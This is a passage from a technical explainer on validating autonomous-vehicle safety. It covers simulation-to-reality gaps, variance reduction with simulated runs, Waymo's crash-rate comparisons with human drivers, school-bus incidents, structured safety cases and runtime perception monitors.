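The samples are small, so some of these differences are much better supported than others. If the end-to-end system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, all five failures would occur in the same setting in only 0.8% of such experiments. For the modular system's four failures, the figure is 7.7%. Four failures in eight real runs are compatible with a true failure rate from 16% to 84%, so the exact match with mixed reality is partly luck.

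In separate driving tests, the simulated car travelled 0.87 metres farther than the real car, which covered 2.87 metres. Its turning radius was 45% smaller than the real car's on left turns, compared with 14% on right turns. Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that the simulated car had been calibrated on right turns. They also report that its average speed was 0.43 m/s lower than the real car's 0.61 m/s, which is hard to reconcile with it travelling farther in the same three seconds.

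Putting the real vehicle in the loop removed nearly all of these motion errors, because the same car was driving. The end-to-end system still had false failures, which more realistic motion can't prevent if they come from the camera images.

This experiment used a model car, simple tracks and a simulator that wasn't fully photorealistic. The researchers acknowledge that these conditions may have widened the gap between simulation and reality. The results show that a simulated test can wrongly pass or fail a system, but they don't show how often this happens with a full-size car in a commercial simulator.

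### Validating a camera model for one claim

The same experiment shows why calling a camera model "realistic" in general terms isn't enough. The researchers compared 800 matching images from each type of test using 12 similarity measures. One of them, structural similarity, compares small patches of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. For scenes with obstacles, it was 0.21 between simulated and real images and 0.93 between mixed and real ones.

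The mixed images were clearly closer to the real ones, but the researchers did not decide in advance how close was close enough. Whole-image scores can also hide errors in small but important objects. If the dark-coated pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels of a two-megapixel image, she takes up 0.05% of it, and a simulator could leave her out while lowering the average similarity by only a few thousandths.

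To validate a camera model, engineers should therefore start from the claim that the simulation has to support. They then need matching real and simulated runs, a metric, a tolerance and a description of the conditions the claim covers. For the dusk crossing, these could be:

| Part of the validation | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The simulation doesn't substantially overstate how early the car detects a pedestrian |
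| Conditions | Dusk, dry roads, up to 50 km/h, light and dark coats, one camera and one detector version |
| Paired runs | 59 varied crossings on a proving ground, each rebuilt in the simulator |
| Metric | Simulated minus real distance at first detection |
| Tolerance | At most 2 metres |

The tolerance comes from the 2-metre safety margin in the earlier braking calculation. The tolerance limits only errors in the dangerous direction, so a simulator in which the detector finds pedestrians too late can pass even if it causes many false alarms. If the detector never finds the dummy, the engineers count its detection distance as zero.

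They also have to look at individual crossings, because the average error may be zero even if the simulator overstates the distance by 6 metres for people in dark coats and understates it by 6 metres for people in light ones. If the error exceeds the tolerance in none of the 59 crossings, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that it would do so in at most 5% of similar crossings. This holds only if the crossings are independent and represent the stated conditions. If the engineers adjusted the simulated camera's noise or exposure to match these crossings, they would need new crossings for the validation.

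Even a successfully validated simulator can miss many rare failures. In a million simulated crossings, up to 50,000 could overstate the detection distance by more than 2 metres, and these could include most of the dangerous ones. Lowering that share to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 paired crossings, which is as many real crossings as engineers would need to show the same failure rate for the detector directly. The validated simulator still helps them find faults and decide what to test on the track, but its results alone can't show that failures are rare.

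A change to the camera, detector or simulator may invalidate the comparison between simulated and real-road results. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest working out which claims the change affects, instead of repeating every test or assuming that all the claims still hold. They don't yet have a tested method for doing this.

### Using simulation to improve a real average

Sim2Val combines real and simulated results without assuming that they agree. Luo and colleagues start with n scenes that a car has driven both in reality and in simulation. In each scene, F is the real result and G the simulated one, for example the closest distance to another vehicle. They also simulate k further scenes from the same kind of driving, with results G′. The estimate of the real average is:

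estimate = (1/n) × Σ (F − βG) + (1/k) × Σ βG′

The number β sets how strongly the simulation adjusts the real average. Suppose the paired scenes average a distance of 10 metres in reality and 13 in simulation, while the additional scenes average 12.5 metres in simulation. This suggests that the paired scenes had slightly longer distances than usual. With β = 1, the estimate is 10 − 13 + 12.5 = 9.5 metres. If the simulated distances are always 3 metres too long, the error cancels out because the formula subtracts it once and adds it once.

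The paired and additional scenes are independent, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(F − βG)/n + β² Var(G)/k

Expanding the first term gives:

variance = [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G)]/n + β² Var(G) × (n + k)/(nk)

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the value with the smallest variance:

β = k/(n + k) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G)

Putting this back into the formula, with ρ as the correlation between F and G, leaves:

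variance = Var(F)/n × [1 − ρ² k/(n + k)]

The part outside the brackets is the variance from the real runs alone. This is the same principle as prediction-powered inference, with simulated results in place of machine labels.

Luo and colleagues tested this on real drives with a neural reconstruction simulator. At intersections, they had 138 real scenes paired with simulated versions, plus 781 scenes that were only simulated. Using the simulations reduced the variance of their estimate of the closest distance to another vehicle by 83%, from 1.04 to 0.18. They calculate that reaching the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real scenes.

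The reported correlation of 0.995 would actually give 870 scenes. The figure of 807 fits the reported variances, which imply a correlation of about 0.988. The difference is minor, but the table shows how much the benefit depends on a very high correlation when n is 138 and k is 781:

| Correlation | Equivalent number of real scenes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 138 |
| 0.5 | 175 |
| 0.8 | 303 |
| 0.9 | 443 |
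| 0.95 | 592 |
| 0.99 | 826 |
| 1 | 919 |

Even a perfect simulator can't make the 138 real scenes more informative than 919 real scenes, the total number of scenes. The correlation was probably so high partly because the simulator rebuilt the same drives and ran the same driving policy. The simulator is internal to NVIDIA, which developed it and employs most of the researchers, so outsiders can't easily check how well it would do elsewhere.

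### What a poor simulator costs

If the simulator's results are unrelated to the real ones, ρ is close to zero, and so is the best β. The estimate is then almost the same as the ordinary average of the real results. The engineers have wasted computing time, but the simulator hasn't made their answer systematically wrong.

Luo and colleagues encountered this with a four-legged robot, whose simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07. Using the simulation reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then trained a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command, which reduced the variance by 6% at best. They write that reaching the same variance without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests, but that figure leaves out the pairs of simulated and real results used to train the model. A 6% reduction in variance is equivalent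 to only about 6% more tests.

Protection against a bad simulator depends on how engineers choose the scenes. If the paired scenes come from ordinary traffic and the additional ones from unusually dense traffic, the simulated distances will differ between the two sets for a reason unrelated to the real average. The formula will then shift the estimate in the wrong direction, and adding more simulated scenes won't correct it. Choosing β from the same pairs also introduces a small bias, which engineers can avoid by using separate data.

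### Why an average distance doesn't give a collision rate

A precise average can hide rare collisions. Suppose one car's closest distance to other vehicles is 10 metres in every scene, while another's is 10.1 metres in 99 of 100 scenes and zero in the last, where it collides. Both average about 10 metres. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and would need to be extended to measure rare extremes.

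Engineers could apply the same formula to collisions by setting F to 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, but the result is misleading if none of 138 real scenes contains a collision. The data then provide no information about how well simulated collisions predict real ones. The formula sets β to zero and calculates a variance of zero, which wrongly implies that collisions certainly never happen. The failure-free formula correctly shows that the rate could still be as high as 2.2% per scene.

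Running more simulations has limited benefit. Suppose the car collides in one of every 10,000 real scenes, and the simulator reproduces half of these collisions and produces an equal number of false alarms. The correlation between simulated and real outcomes is then about 0.5, so even unlimited simulation reduces the variance of the estimated collision rate by only 25%. Engineers would need 750,000 real scenes instead of a million to estimate the rate to within 10%.

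### Bounding the gap for every state

*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) gives a bound on the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. The bound depends on the vehicle's state x, such as its position and speed, and on the command u. Despite the paper's title, the method does not compare a simulator with the road.

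An earlier version assumed that the simulator always gives the same result for the same state and command. The researchers used a controller based on that assumption to steer a small wheeled robot in a simulator with random noise, and 44 of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. The new gap function γ therefore has to satisfy the following condition for each state variable:

|average next state in the simulator − next state in the model| ≤ γ(x, u)

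To find γ, the researchers choose a set of states so that no possible state is more than a distance ε from the nearest chosen one. For every chosen state and every command, they run the simulator m times and average the results. They then fit a function g that lies above each measured gap by a margin δ, and make it as low as possible. If they use the same margin δ throughout, the bound is:

γ(x, u) = g(x, u) + L ε + δ

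The term L ε covers the states between the chosen ones, with L limiting how quickly the gap and the fitted function can change. The margins allow for the limited number of runs. If V is the largest possible variance of the simulator's result, the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 3V/(δ² m), where δ is the margin and m is the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, a margin of 5 cm and 400 runs, the probability is at least 97%.

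The method requires a known limit V on the noise, a finite number of commands, and a bounded range of states. It also assumes that small changes in the state never cause sudden jumps in the average result, which may not hold where a tyre loses grip or emergency braking switches on. The constant L limits how quickly the average result can change with the state. According to the paper, engineers can estimate L from data, but the estimate can be too low if a jump lies between the chosen states.

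The guarantee limits only the gap in the average next state, so a single noisy run can deviate further. The proof also gives the 97% separately for each combination of state and command, while a car passes through many states in one drive.

The researchers demonstrate the method on the wheeled robot and a pendulum. Applying it to a car would be much harder. Four state variables, each divided into 24 intervals, give about 332,000 states. Simulating each state 400 times for each of ten commands would take 1.3 billion steps. To measure the gap between simulation and the road in the same way, engineers would have to put a real car into each of those states 400 times for every command.

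## What driving on public roads has shown

Tests on public roads have no reality gap, but vehicles must drive a very long distance before the tests show anything about rare harm. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has a driverless fleet that has now driven far enough for a useful comparison with human drivers.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Its online data hub compares Waymo's crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the hub's percentages. The intervals come from the Poisson model and assume the human rate is known exactly.

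| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Rates per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 and 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 and 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 and 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |

The human crash rates are based on billions of miles, so chance hardly affects them. Errors in constructing the benchmark may matter more, but the intervals don't account for them. The count of three serious crashes may also rise, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms its severity. Three more would lower the reduction to 90%.

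Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. In 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, applied it to 56.7 million miles. The paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. An earlier paper by the same group, covering 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes.

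### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of the US car insurers, released its own comparison as a preprint in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same urban areas. It left out freeways, where the driverless cars didn't yet operate.

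| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo per million miles | Humans per million miles | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Injury but no death | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Not fatal, injury unknown | 7 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.72 (0.34 to 1.50) |
| Death | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 (0 to 3.3) |

The Poisson model gives the last interval, which the study leaves blank. Even if all seven of Waymo's unknown cases involved an injury and none of the human ones did, Waymo's injury rate would still be 72% lower than the human rate.

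Because US operators have to report much smaller incidents than human drivers do, Teoh and colleagues read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This judgement determines the result:

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reported incident on a public road | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
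| Those that a person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Those that a person would clearly report | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |

The first row is not a like-for-like comparison, because it counts scratches on robotaxis but only those human crashes serious enough for a police record. Teoh and colleagues used the second row, the more cautious of the remaining two. Their study's funding and method are independent, but Waymo supplied the mileage and most of the incident descriptions. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

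### What remains open on deaths

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its 271.3 million miles are close to the 272 million that the failure-free formula requires at the US death rate. But that formula assumes no deaths, an unchanged system and a representative mix of roads.

In the insurance institute's data, human drivers on city streets in the same regions were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo had three confirmed crashes with serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. If none was fatal, the 95% upper limit on Waymo's fatal crash rate is 1.1 per 100 million miles, half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the upper limit is 2.9, which is above the human rate.

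Waymo also cites simulations of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they cover only the ways in which humans cause fatal crashes. A driverless car could have fewer such crashes and still kill someone through a failure that humans don't have, such as not detecting a pedestrian in plain view.

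### Choices in the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways and weights each part of a city by how much Waymo's cars drive there. The weighting matters because crash rates vary widely between places. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Compared with the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have 66% fewer injury crashes instead of 90% fewer.

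The choice of comparison area has a similar effect. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.28 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for the streets it serves is about 4.6 before any correction for unreported crashes, more than three times as high. Dense city streets probably do have more crashes, but much of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depends on adjusting the benchmark for where it drives.

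The hub also corrects for crashes that human drivers never report. It divides the recorded rate of injury crashes by 0.68, on the assumption that the police don't hear of 32% of such crashes. It makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the human rates in those comparisons are probably slightly too low, which puts Waymo at a disadvantage.

The hub also counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. Suppose two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide. There was one crash in 200 miles, but each driver had one in 100. A robotaxi that has one crash in 100 miles is exactly as good as they are, although it would look twice as bad next to the rate of one per 200. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so the choice has a large effect:

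| Benchmark for injury crashes | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 82% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 74% |
| Crashes instead of crashed vehicles | 2.1 | 68% |
| Both changes | 1.4 | 53% |

Counting crashes would be a mistake, so the last two rows are not serious estimates. The second row is a defensible lower figure.

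Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so Waymo's advantage may come mostly from automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had a 92% lower rate of injury claims than all human-driven cars, and a 90% lower rate than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, although the comparison rests on only two Waymo injury claims. No comparable rate exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

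Empty cars also reduce injuries. In the insurance institute's study, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of the crashes with empty cars caused only property damage, compared with 55% of those with occupied ones. This benefits people on the road, but it isn't evidence of better driving.

### Blame and crash types

Neither comparison accounts for who was at fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Counting only those ten in Waymo's crash rate would be unfair to human drivers, because their benchmark includes every crash, even though they are often blameless too. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes* reviewed 45 serious crashes in 2025 and found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was caused by a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off.

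Rear-end crashes show the difference between causing a crash and being involved in one. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead at 9% of the human rate (95% interval 2% to 37%). They were struck from behind at 60% of the human rate (35% to 103%), so the data don't establish a reduction in those crashes. The hub's data show the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that humans would have had, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for humans.

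*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares the share of each crash type among driverless crashes with its share among human crashes. This comparison doesn't require mileage, so it can include companies that publish none. The paper uses 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024, up to 576 of them driverless, and national police data for human crashes.

Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes under every definition of a reportable crash. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share, so if these made up 10% of human drivers' crashes, they would make up 2.3% to 4.6% of driverless cars' crashes.

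A language model sorted the crash descriptions into types, which matched the structured federal data in 74% of the cases that could be checked. Its errors made the difference in single-vehicle crashes look smaller than it was. There was no direct check for turns across a path, and the difference there disappeared in one of the strictest indirect checks.

The share of crashes of each type also can't show which driver is safer. If human drivers have 10 turning crashes and 90 others, turning crashes make up 10% of their total. If an automated car has the same 10 turning crashes and 270 others, they make up under 4%, although the car crashes almost three times as often.

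In the preprint, Jang also found that tows can be a misleading measure of crash severity in the federal records. Fleet operators tow a robotaxi whenever it can't resume driving itself, even after a light impact. If researchers count any tow as a sign of a severe crash, severe reversing crashes appear ten times as common among driverless cars as among human-driven ones. If they count only tows of the other vehicle, no severe reversing crash remains.

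### New cities, weather and software

Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo operates in 15 US cities, but the crash comparison covers only five areas, none with much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways and can't be adjusted for the time of day, because human mileage is available only as an annual average.

Insurers face the question of transfer directly when they have to set a price for a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, combines a city's own crash record with the average of the others. In simplified form, the weight on the city's own record is:

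Z = N τ²/(N τ² + 1)

N is the number of crashes in the city, and τ describes how much crash rates differ between cities. With 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities, the weights ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, so more than half of each estimate came from elsewhere. A low weight can mean that a city has few crashes or that the cities have similar crash rates, so it doesn't prove that results transfer badly.

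In a new city, N is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the other cities and on τ. With a common default assumption about τ, the predicted range for a new city spanned several orders of magnitude. Jang therefore chose a narrower assumption, so part of the final precision comes from that choice and not from the data. The preprint also estimates that it would take about 12 cities to detect whether borrowing information mainly from similar cities improves the predictions.

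The same problem applies to software, because Waymo pools the data from all its releases. The fleet drove 50.7 million miles between the March and June editions of the hub, or about 17 million a month. Human drivers would have had about 64 injury crashes over a month's mileage, but only 3.6 serious crashes and 0.4 fatal ones. If a release were in use for one month, the injury crashes would therefore be enough to reveal that it had lost most of Waymo's advantage. But even a month without a serious crash would barely show, at 95% confidence, that the release is better than human drivers on serious injuries, and it would show almost nothing about deaths.

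### Small and supervised fleets

Teoh and colleagues couldn't calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors Cruise and Zoox, which hadn't published suitable mileage. Even with that data, a small fleet would have trouble supporting a strong safety claim. At Waymo's benchmark rates, average human drivers would have an 81% chance of driving a million miles without being in a serious crash. They would have only a 2.3% chance of avoiding any injury crash over that distance, so a fleet that did would have some evidence that it is safer than they are.

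That evidence depends on the route. If the developer picks quiet streets where humans have a quarter as many injury crashes, a human driver's chance of driving a million miles without one rises to 39%. Waymo's passengers choose their own destinations, which limits the company's ability to select easy routes, although it still chooses the cities and streets it serves.

A safety driver makes the results harder to interpret. If a car would have ten crashes per million miles by itself and the driver prevents nine of them, the fleet records only one per million miles, and its crash rate would rise tenfold without the driver. Supervision also doesn't prevent every crash. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel.

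### School buses and ambulances

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. A car that drives past usually hits nobody, so the violation doesn't appear in crash statistics.

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a driverless Waymo car stopping at a school bus and then driving around it while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October and considered similar earlier incidents likely, given how far the fleet had driven. In Austin, the school district used footage from cameras on its buses to count illegal passes by Waymo cars. By 20 November it had found 19 since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week.

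Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November and filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles in December. The district reported further violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

None of this was visible in the crash rates. Understanding AI reports that Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes was 80% in June 2025, before the Atlanta video, and Waymo's hub put it at 82% in March 2026. To tell whether a fix works, engineers need the number of violations per stopped bus, which they can measure by staging encounters with a real bus on a closed road.

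Crash data is similarly poor at showing when robotaxis obstruct emergency crews. San Francisco's fire department had already recorded 55 cases of interference in 2023 by early August, involving Waymo and Cruise. Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that in March 2026, when the problem was already well known, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a shooting in Austin. A delay like that can lead to a death without any collision. The firefighters' logs revealed the pattern, but there is no comparable national count to show whether later changes have reduced it.

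Crash statistics also depend on complete reports. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later imposed a consent order because the company had failed to report the crash fully.

### Evidence that comes after release

The best evidence that driverless cars cause fewer injuries than human drivers comes from operating them without a driver on public roads, where they could injure people. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, a fleet must drive at least 14 million driverless miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it causes fewer serious injuries. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix in 2020 and drove 74,000 driverless miles that year. Its total reached about 10 million by the end of 2023 and did not pass 14 million until the fifth year of service.

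Using the record to justify a company's first release is circular. Waymo describes the hub as a check made after deployment and says it uses other methods beforehand to decide whether a release is safe enough. The record is much better suited to deciding whether a service should continue or grow.

In each new city, the crash rate is again uncertain at first because the cars have driven few miles there. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven 555,000 driverless miles in Austin and had two police-reportable crashes there, a rate per mile 3% higher than that of human drivers. The 95% interval ran from about an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. Starting with few cars limits the harm if driving in a new city turns out to be dangerous, but the company also takes longer to find out.

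## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

Staged crossings, simulations and road records each support only part of the claim that a car is safe. Manufacturers combine this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

### A safety case for the dusk crossing

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its car fails to stop in time in at most one of 1,000 dusk crossings, on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h. That limit is far too lax for a real product, but it keeps the numbers small. The engineers divide the claim into sub-claims:

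| Sub-claim | Evidence | Rests mainly on | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers everyone who may cross | Expert review, accident reports | Judgement | Nobody has forgotten a kind of pedestrian |
| The detector reports the pedestrian too late in at most 0.8 of 1,000 crossings | 4,600 staged crossings without a late report | Statistics | Staged crossings resemble real ones |
| After a timely report, the car fails to stop in at most 0.2 of 1,000 crossings | 18,400 simulated crossings without a failure | Simulation | Simulated delays and brakes match the car's |
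| The reference positions are right | Independent measurement of a sample | Statistics | Both measurements don't share an error |
| The car drives itself only on dry roads | Track tests, drive logs | Statistics and judgement | The car recognises a wet road in time |
| The manufacturer will notice if any of this changes | Monitoring plan | Judgement | The cars record the right events |

The two failure limits add up to one in 1,000. Each has 97.5% confidence, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The engineers allotted most of the permitted failures to the detector because testing it requires staged crossings, which cost more than simulated ones. Even so, the 4,600 staged crossings take 48 days on the track.

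The simulated sub-claim may be the weaker of the two, even though it has more runs behind it. If 59 real braking runs all matched the simulator, it could still be wrong in 5% of crossings, as with the 59 paired crossings used to check a camera model. That is 250 times the failure rate the engineers claim. The sub-claim otherwise depends on their judgement that braking physics is well understood and that the simulator runs the same planning software as the car.

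*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* sets out a general structure for such arguments, with branches for the requirements, the data, the design, the measured performance and problems that emerge in operation. One easily forgotten sub-claim in this structure is that results from the development version still apply if developers shrink the network or reduce its numerical precision to fit the car's computer.

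### Doubt about the argument itself

The same paper uses a method from 2011 for checking, at each step, whether the stated context is right, whether the evidence is sound and whether the evidence supports the claim. In the dusk example, the context is wrong if a street-cleaning lorry has just wetted a road described as dry. The evidence is unsound if the 4,600 crossings used only three dummies and five coats. Even sound evidence of timely detection doesn't support the claim if the detector loses the woman again before the car has stopped.

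The argument may also omit a whole hazard. Suppose the car stops correctly, the woman bends down in front of the bonnet to pick up her keys, and the car drives off again. Every sub-claim in the table can still be true, because none of them is about starting again. More staged crossings won't reveal the gap if each test ends when the car stops. Engineers are more likely to find the gap by asking a separate team to look for flaws in the argument, or by checking the argument against accident reports.

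Combinations of driving manoeuvres cause similar gaps. Sifakis told 肖 that a car performs about 15 manoeuvres, and that engineers can verify each one separately but must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres form 105 pairs, not counting larger combinations.

To sort these doubts, *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* borrows a scale of four levels from Dow, who published it in 2012:

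| Level | Kind of doubt | At the dusk crossing | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chance in the world | Whether the next pedestrian wears a dark coat | Measuring how often it happens |
| 2 | Statistical confidence | Whether 4,600 successes were partly luck | More independent crossings |
| 3 | Relevance and completeness of the evidence | Whether the dummies represent real pedestrians | Comparison with recorded traffic |
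| 4 | Understanding of the system and its surroundings | Whether coats, backgrounds or something else cause the misses | Experiments that change one thing at a time |

Ordinary test statistics address only the first two levels. At the fourth, engineers may have no reliable numbers at all.

For pedestrian recognition, the paper places the definition of a pedestrian at the fourth level and suggests requiring the car to detect every obstacle, human or not. It would then not matter whether a man pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian. But the car would brake for plastic bags unless it learned to tell them from people, which would bring back part of the original problem. The paper also suggests restricting the operating conditions and continuing to collect evidence after release. It cites an earlier project that produced a convincing case for a much simpler learned function, but those researchers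 could describe the function's environment and model with high certainty, which is not possible for city traffic at dusk.

### Why multiplying confidence figures can mislead

A reviewer may want one number for the whole case. If each of the six sub-claims had 95% confidence, multiplying the six values would give 0.95⁶, or 74%.

Combining confidence from tests with confidence from expert judgement mixes different quantities. The confidence level of a failure-free test limits how often an unacceptable system would pass the test. An expert's 95% confidence that the definition of a pedestrian is complete is a belief that doesn't come from a test procedure.

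Even if all six figures were probabilities, multiplying them would assume that the doubts are independent. If the sub-claims could only be false together, through one shared cause such as a wrong definition of a pedestrian, the chance that all six hold would be 95%. If no two could be false at once, it would be 70%. The product also ignores forgotten hazards and falls as the case becomes more detailed. Splitting the case into 20 sub-claims at 95% each gives 36%, while a single vague claim at 95% gives 95%, so a manufacturer could raise its score by explaining less.

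Multiplying the test methods' chances of error can make a safety case look too strong, because the methods can share errors, just as redundant sensors do. If track tests and simulation each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing the detector, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1% of cases. If half of each 10% comes from a wrong definition that both methods use, both will be wrong in 5.3% of cases.

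Doubt about the argument matters most when the claimed failure rate is very low. Suppose a safety case supports a rate of one in a million crossings, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound and the real rate is one in 1,000. The expected rate is then 11 in a million. Another hundred million simulations would barely change this rate, because nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is unsound.

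Formal methods such as Bayesian networks and belief functions can combine confidence. As *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out, they need reliable confidence values as inputs, and those depend partly on judgement. It seems more useful to combine only the statistical limits and to list every other assumption beside an observation that would refute it. For example, the assumption that staged crossings resemble real ones fails if recordings show many pedestrians in darker clothes than any of the dummies wore.

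### Monitors that notice errors

A runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the main software while the car drives and triggers a safe reaction when a check fails. The safety argument can then rely partly on the monitor detecting errors in time, instead of entirely on the main software being correct.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes a monitor for a car with two learned detectors, one using a camera and one using lidar. The monitor calculates a safety zone from the car's speed, steering angle and other values, and compares only the objects detected inside it. Both detectors must report each object, and their reports must agree within thresholds that come from a hazard analysis. If they don't, another component chooses a reaction, since a Level 4 car can't rely on a driver to take over. The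 researchers tried the monitor on a model car in a laboratory and judged it qualitatively, so the experiment gives no error rates.

An invented example shows why those rates matter. Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian too late in one of 1,000 dusk crossings, and the car meets one such crossing every 100 km. Over a million kilometres, the detector makes ten late reports. The engineers can set the monitor to one of three sensitivities. The last column uses the earlier assumption that one in 100 unneeded braking events leads to a rear-end collision.

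| Sensitivity | Late reports caught | Not caught | False alarms | Rear-end collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 1 | 720 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 7 | 3 | 60 | 0.6 |
| Low | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.1 |

At high sensitivity and 50 km/h, the car has only one false alarm in 28 hours, but almost 99% of its alarms are false, and the monitor causes nearly as many collisions as the late reports it catches would have caused. The earlier limit on unneeded braking was one event per 40,000 km, or 25 per million km. Only the lowest sensitivity meets this limit, and it catches only half of the late reports.

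A milder reaction makes false alarms less dangerous. If the car only slows from 50 to 40 km/h, it needs its first detection at 20 metres instead of 27, and the car behind is less likely to hit it.

The monitor needs its own sub-claims in the safety case. To show with 95% confidence that it catches at least 90% of late reports, engineers need 29 independent late reports, all of them caught. If one crossing in 1,000 produces a late report, that takes about 29,000 crossings. Showing directly that the monitored car fails in at most one of 10,000 crossings takes 30,000 crossings, so testing the monitor separately saves almost no crossings unless the engineers provoke the errors. They can delete the woman from the camera's object list, but this tests only the comparison, not whether the lidar detects the people the camera really misses. An alarm also counts as a catch only if the car still has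 room to stop.

False alarms are easier to test because each one appears in the log and the 120,000 km calculated earlier for unneeded braking would be enough.

Monitors for unfamiliar inputs are harder to validate. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* gives the reasons: engineers can't say exactly which inputs are unfamiliar, such inputs are rare, and nobody knows how many of the detector's errors they cause.

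### Checking the assumptions after release

After release, the manufacturer can compare the assumptions in the safety case with what the fleet records. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 100 km a day with the low-sensitivity monitor. They should produce an average of 1.5 alarms a day, and seven or more in one day would occur by chance only about once in three years. A day with seven alarms is therefore a good reason to look for a change in the software, the sensors or the traffic. The monitor raises no alarm if both sensors miss a pedestrian, so the manufacturer also needs randomly chosen recordings and reports from outside the company.

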